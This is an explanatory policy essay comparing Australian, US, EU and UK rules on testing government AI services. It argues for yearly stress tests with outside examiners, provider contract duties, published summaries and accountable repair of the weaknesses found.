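None of the main rules on government AI in Australia, the United States, the European Union or Britain requires a yearly test against all four kinds of fault. The Australian and American rules apply only to national bodies, although states, counties and cities answer most emergency calls and run most traffic lights. An agency that wants a yearly test therefore has to decide for itself who runs it, who sees the results and what happens if the service fails.

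### Australia's optional "must"

Australia has the most specific rules. In July 2025, its Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which advises the government on technology, released a technical standard for AI. Its *Statement 28* requires agencies to test safety measures by fault injection and other failure tests, and to test reliability under extreme conditions. They should also have a red team attack the system. *Statement 38* requires them to test periodically after launch and to monitor how the system detects faults, switches to backups and recovers.

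But an agency "must" do these things only if it wants to meet the standard, according to the *Introduction* by the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). The DTA's *Preparedness and operations* "strongly" recommends applying the standard but doesn't require it. The standard also doesn't define "periodically". The DTA's *Statement 33* requires plans for keeping critical systems running, but it mentions testing those plans only in its explanatory notes, which are usually not mandatory.

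A separate AI policy is binding. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025), the current version took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers national government bodies other than defence, the intelligence agencies and some government-owned corporations. According to the agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, the bodies covered must review each high-risk use of AI at least every 12 months and tell a board or senior executive whether it works as intended and whether its risks are under control. They have until 30 April 2027 to apply the policy to existing uses they haven't yet assessed.

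A manager could probably satisfy the policy's review requirement without running a test, using a year of accuracy figures and complaints. These wouldn't show what happens when the provider's service goes down. An agency can find out by running the standard's fault injection tests a month before the review is due, so that the board sees how the service performed under each fault.

### The American yearly review

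The United States briefly had a rule closer to a yearly test. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024) required federal agencies to review any AI that affected people's safety or rights, both after significant changes and at least once a year. Officials who neither developed nor operated the AI had to oversee each review, which had to include a new test of the AI's performance in real conditions.

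Even this wasn't a stress test, because the memo called for test conditions as close as possible to those in which the AI would work. For most services that means an ordinary day, so an agency could have passed every year without disconnecting anything. Few agencies probably reached their first yearly review, because the requirements applied from December 2024 and a new administration withdrew the memo four months later.

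Its replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets no interval for tests or reviews. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, and afterwards they must carry out tests and periodic human reviews "where feasible". Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review its impact assessment, but that person may work for the team that operates it. The AI must also have a fail-safe when practicable. The duty that clearly recurs every year is the inventory of AI uses, which OMB collects from nearly all agencies.

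The 2025 memo set a strong penalty by requiring agencies to stop any high-impact use that didn't follow its minimum practices. Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document that these uses complied. FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the requirements. Some had, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Others still had work to do or had reclassified some of their uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

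Reclassifying a use may be correct. The memo's rules apply when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, so a tool that only transcribes interviews might not qualify. But reclassifying is also the easiest way to comply, much like raising a tolerance after a failed test. OMB lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, such as deciding on benefits. An agency that decides a listed use doesn't qualify must give written reasons and publish a summary, so outsiders can at least see that it made the decision.

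### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to both local and national services. Its list of high-risk uses includes ranking emergency calls and deciding who gets public benefits. A high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups, and must resist attacks such as data poisoning. These duties come closest to covering all four kinds of fault. They fall mainly on the seller, which must test the system before sale and monitor it afterwards.

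An agency that uses the system has to monitor it too. If the agency has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the company and the authorities. An agency that builds its own system also takes on the company's duties. But the Act doesn't require a yearly exercise, and testing a product before sale can't show whether a particular night shift can work without the system. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as these, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

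Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers cyberattacks and other failures of networks and IT systems, not AI specifically. According to IBTimes UK, it would extend existing rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require serious incidents to be reported within 24 hours. In 2025, the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attacks are "wake up call" for businesses* described plans to let the technology secretary order regulated organisations to strengthen their defences. Whether the law should cover government services is undecided, and ministers plan an amendment that would require a review of the question.

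After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the prime minister ordered an expert-led review at the department and a rapid assessment of cyber defences across government. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that the review is also meant to produce lessons for the rest of government. Since the department says it had rehearsed its response, the reviewers could compare the rehearsals with what happened and identify problems nobody had practised for. But both measures respond to a single attack, and neither commits any department to a yearly test.

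| Rule | Does it bind agencies? | How often must they test or review? | What does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian technical standard | No | "Periodically" | Failures, bad inputs and heavy use; attacks only as a recommendation |
| Australian AI policy | Yes, at national level | Yearly review of high-risk uses | Risks in general |
| US memo of 2024 | Not since April 2025 | Yearly review with a test | Performance in real conditions |
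| US memo of 2025 | Yes, at federal level | No fixed interval | Performance and security in general |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but high-risk rules start in December 2027 | No fixed interval for agencies | Errors, faults and attacks, mainly as duties on the seller |
| UK Bill | Not yet law | No yearly AI test | Security and resilience of networks and IT systems |

### Who runs the test

An agency knows its own service best and can test it cheaply and often. But a manager who chooses the scenario, runs the exercise and grades the result can make the test easier at each step, perhaps without intending to.

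British experience suggests that outside checks find problems that departments miss. Independent reviewers now verify the resilience of departments' critical IT systems. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Cyber threats*, a summary of a 2025 parliamentary report, they found it lower than expected, with fundamental weaknesses. The committee welcomed the checks but warned that departments had underestimated the threat. The reviewers may not have been right in every case, and they may feel they have to find something. Still, departments that relied on their own judgement would have continued to overestimate their safety.

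Outside examiners are expensive, and they may not know that the night shift keeps its paper cards in a locked office. A reasonable compromise is for the agency to run the exercise while an outsider makes the decisions the agency could most easily skew in its own favour. In the invented dispatch centre, the examiner could pick two of the year's eight faults, attend one exercise and re-mark a sample of the results. Suppose staff handle 180 calls in a drill and the centre's own markers count 18 bad rankings as correct. If the examiner re-marks 30 calls chosen at random, the sample has about a 97 percent chance of including at least one of the 18.

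Neighbouring agencies can examine one another for little more than the cost of travel. If two counties examine each other, though, each has a reason to be lenient in the hope of similar treatment. With three counties, A can examine B, B can examine C and C can examine A, so that no county examines its own examiner. Consultants have a similar conflict of interest if the service's manager hires them and decides whether to rehire them. They should report to someone else, such as the county's auditor.

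### Voluntary or mandatory

ENISA's handbook allows for both voluntary and mandatory stress tests. A voluntary test is easier to start, and participants may be more open about their weaknesses if they don't expect a penalty. But the agencies with the most weaknesses to hide can opt out. If 10 of a region's 30 counties volunteer and nine pass, the region learns very little about the other 20, which are probably less prepared.

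A mandatory test covers every agency and makes results easier to compare, but it also encourages agencies to do the minimum. Some will argue about definitions, as the American reclassifications may show. Others will give guarded answers, and an authority with two inspectors can't check them all.

Public services should probably be required to run the test but not be punished for failing it. An agency would face consequences only for skipping the test or leaving a serious weakness unrepaired. The requirement could start with services whose failure can injure people or leave them without money, since testing a chatbot that gives out library opening hours every year would be a poor use of an agency's time.

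Any duty to test needs exceptions, and the American rules for them are worth copying. A chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days, confirm every year that the waiver is still justified and publish a summary of the reasons. The memo also exempts pilot projects if they are kept small and short. An agency should put both limits in writing, for example 500 users and six months.

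### Binding the provider

An agency can simulate an outage on its own by cutting its connection to a provider, but it needs the provider's help to find out how quickly the provider would notice a tampered model or who would answer an emergency call at night. A provider has little reason to help unless the contract requires it.

The existing rules make only mild recommendations on this point. The Australian policy suggests that agencies could use contracts to get information about updates. OMB encourages federal agencies to consider terms on monitoring a product after buying it. It also recommends checking that a supplier hasn't trained its model on the agency's test data. An agency without access to the model may query the service itself or send test cases to the supplier and get the results back. Querying the service is much better for a stress test, because the supplier doesn't see the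 cases in advance or mark its own answers.

A contract for the benefits office's assistant could require the provider to:

- announce every change to the model or its safety filters, and leave time to test before the change goes live
- supply a test account that behaves like the live service and can return the same error messages
- allow fault injection and red-team attacks within agreed limits
- send its own support staff to one exercise a year
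- keep the office's test cases out of its training data
- repair serious faults by a fixed date, or let the office leave without a penalty

The office often buys its assistant from a software firm that rents the model from another company. The firm can't promise what its supplier hasn't agreed to, so the office has to ask for the same terms from the model's owner. If the owner refuses, the office at least knows before signing which failures it won't be able to test.

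A county that pays £30,000 a year is unlikely to get a large AI company to change its standard contract, but a national purchasing body that buys for 200 counties might. It could write the duties into a shared contract that any county can use. Such terms will probably raise the price, and some suppliers may not bid. An agency can reduce both effects by asking for one well-planned exercise a year instead of an unlimited right to test.

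### What to publish

The main argument for publishing results is accountability. Van Loo makes this argument for stress tests in general, and it applies especially to public services, whose users usually can't go elsewhere. A benefits claimant can't switch to another office the way a bank's customers can move their money if it does badly in a test. Pressure to improve therefore has to come from elected representatives, auditors and journalists, who need to know the results to apply it.

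There are two main objections to publishing detailed test results. The first is that they help attackers. A thief could use a sentence such as "staff took nine days to notice a changed bank account." The second is that publication changes how people prepare. Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra warned in 2014 that disclosing stress test results could encourage banks to make choices that help them pass but are otherwise worse. Similarly, an agency that expects bad press if it fails might choose a mild scenario or avoid writing down what went wrong.

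Publishing a summary and keeping the details confidential largely answers the first objection, because the public learns of problems without attackers learning which system to try. The dispatch centre could report that it ran eight exercises, that callers waited more than five minutes in three of them, and that it found 14 weaknesses and repaired 11 by the deadline. If it failed only the cyberattack test, it should not say which test it failed until it has made the repair. The Public Accounts Committee published similar totals when it reported that the British government had identified 319 outdated IT systems by January 2025 and rated about a quarter of them as high-risk.

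A summary can be misleading if the agency writes it alone, so the outside examiner should confirm that it matches the full report. The agency should also set a date for releasing the rest of the report, such as six months after the last repair. Other organisations may need the details sooner. If 30 counties use the same assistant, a county that discovers a dangerous fault should immediately tell the other 29 and the provider in confidence.

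The second objection is harder to answer. Having an outsider choose some of the faults helps, as does using the share of weaknesses repaired on time as the headline figure instead of the share of tests passed. An agency could still improve that figure by reporting only weaknesses that are easy to fix. Agencies can manipulate any published number to some degree, so the examiner also needs to see the original notes from the exercise.

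### After a failure

Each weakness needs a named person, rather than a department, with the budget and authority to fix it, because weaknesses without an owner tend to go unfixed. Australian agencies must keep a register that names the person accountable for each use of AI covered by the policy, and share it with the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) every six months, according to the DTA's *Strategy and oversight*. A board or senior executive must also oversee repairs after a real AI incident. An agency could use the same arrangement for weaknesses found in a test.

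The deadline should depend on the harm the weakness could do and on whether staff would notice it. For example, the dispatch centre might use these rules:

| Result of the test | First response | Repair and retest |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant ranks heart attacks as routine and staff don't notice | Switch off its rankings the same day | Before anyone switches them on again |
| Callers wait eight minutes during an outage | Arrange extra staff within a week | Within 60 days |
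| Staff stay within the tolerance but can't find a phone number | Correct the list that day | At the next exercise |

Someone other than the person who made the repair should do the retest. One clean run is often not enough, because a fault that appears in one run in five has an 80 percent chance of not appearing in a single retest. Fourteen runs on a replica would reduce that chance to about 4 percent.

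Sometimes an agency can't repair a weakness in time, or reasonably decides that the repair costs too much. The 2025 American memo requires the official who accepts the risk of a high-impact use to sign the impact assessment. If an official also had to sign for each unrepaired weakness, the agency couldn't accept it by default. The acceptance should expire after a year, so that a new manager doesn't unknowingly inherit it.

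The most serious consequence is suspension, which both the 2025 American memo and the EU's AI Act can require. Suspension protects people from a dangerous system, but it can also harm them. If a regulator switched off the dispatch centre's assistant on a Friday evening, the ten call-takers could handle only 45 of the 60 calls an hour by hand, and callers would soon wait more than five minutes. The centre would need 14 call-takers to keep up.

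OMB's wording allows for this, since agencies must "safely discontinue" a use that breaks the rules. The centre could switch off the rankings but keep the transcripts, or use the assistant only when more than 45 calls an hour are coming in and have a supervisor check each ranking. It should try these partial suspensions on the replica in advance. If an agency can't suspend its AI without endangering the public, that is a more serious weakness than the one that prompted the suspension, because an outage could remove the system at any moment.

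### The cost for a small agency

Large departments already struggle to find people who could run such tests, and a county with two IT staff would find it even harder. In Britain, one in three cyber security jobs in central government was vacant or filled by an expensive contractor in 2025, according to the Public Accounts Committee. In the United States, the agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC, told FedScoop that funding and staffing were "pressures" both in its AI work and beyond it.

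Suppose it takes 600 hours of work a year to maintain a replica and a set of faults for one AI product, and another 80 to hold an exercise with local staff. With these invented figures, a county that tested alone would spend 680 hours a year. That is more than Craighead County's AI agent would save, since the 70 hours it saved in almost two months would come to roughly 420 a year.

If 12 counties used the same product and shared the replica, each would spend 50 hours on the replica and 80 on its own exercise. The total of 130 hours is less than a third of the time saved. With some exceptions, American federal agencies already have to share the AI code they develop and reuse one another's assessments of AI performance. States could arrange something similar for counties, or pay a university to maintain the replica.

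A shared set of faults will miss a problem that exists in only one county, such as a backup phone line that runs through the same duct as the main one. If the people who wrote the set overlooked something, all 12 counties will overlook it too. The counties should therefore share the software tests but hold their own staff exercises, and each could add one fault of its own to the shared set every year.

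A county that can't find partners can start much smaller. It could spend an afternoon talking through an outage, run 20 known cases through the system after each update, and have staff work without the AI for an hour in a quiet period. This would take perhaps 60 hours and leave many faults untested, especially cyberattacks. If even that is too much, the county should reconsider whether it can afford the AI system, since the purchase price doesn't include the cost of handling its failures.
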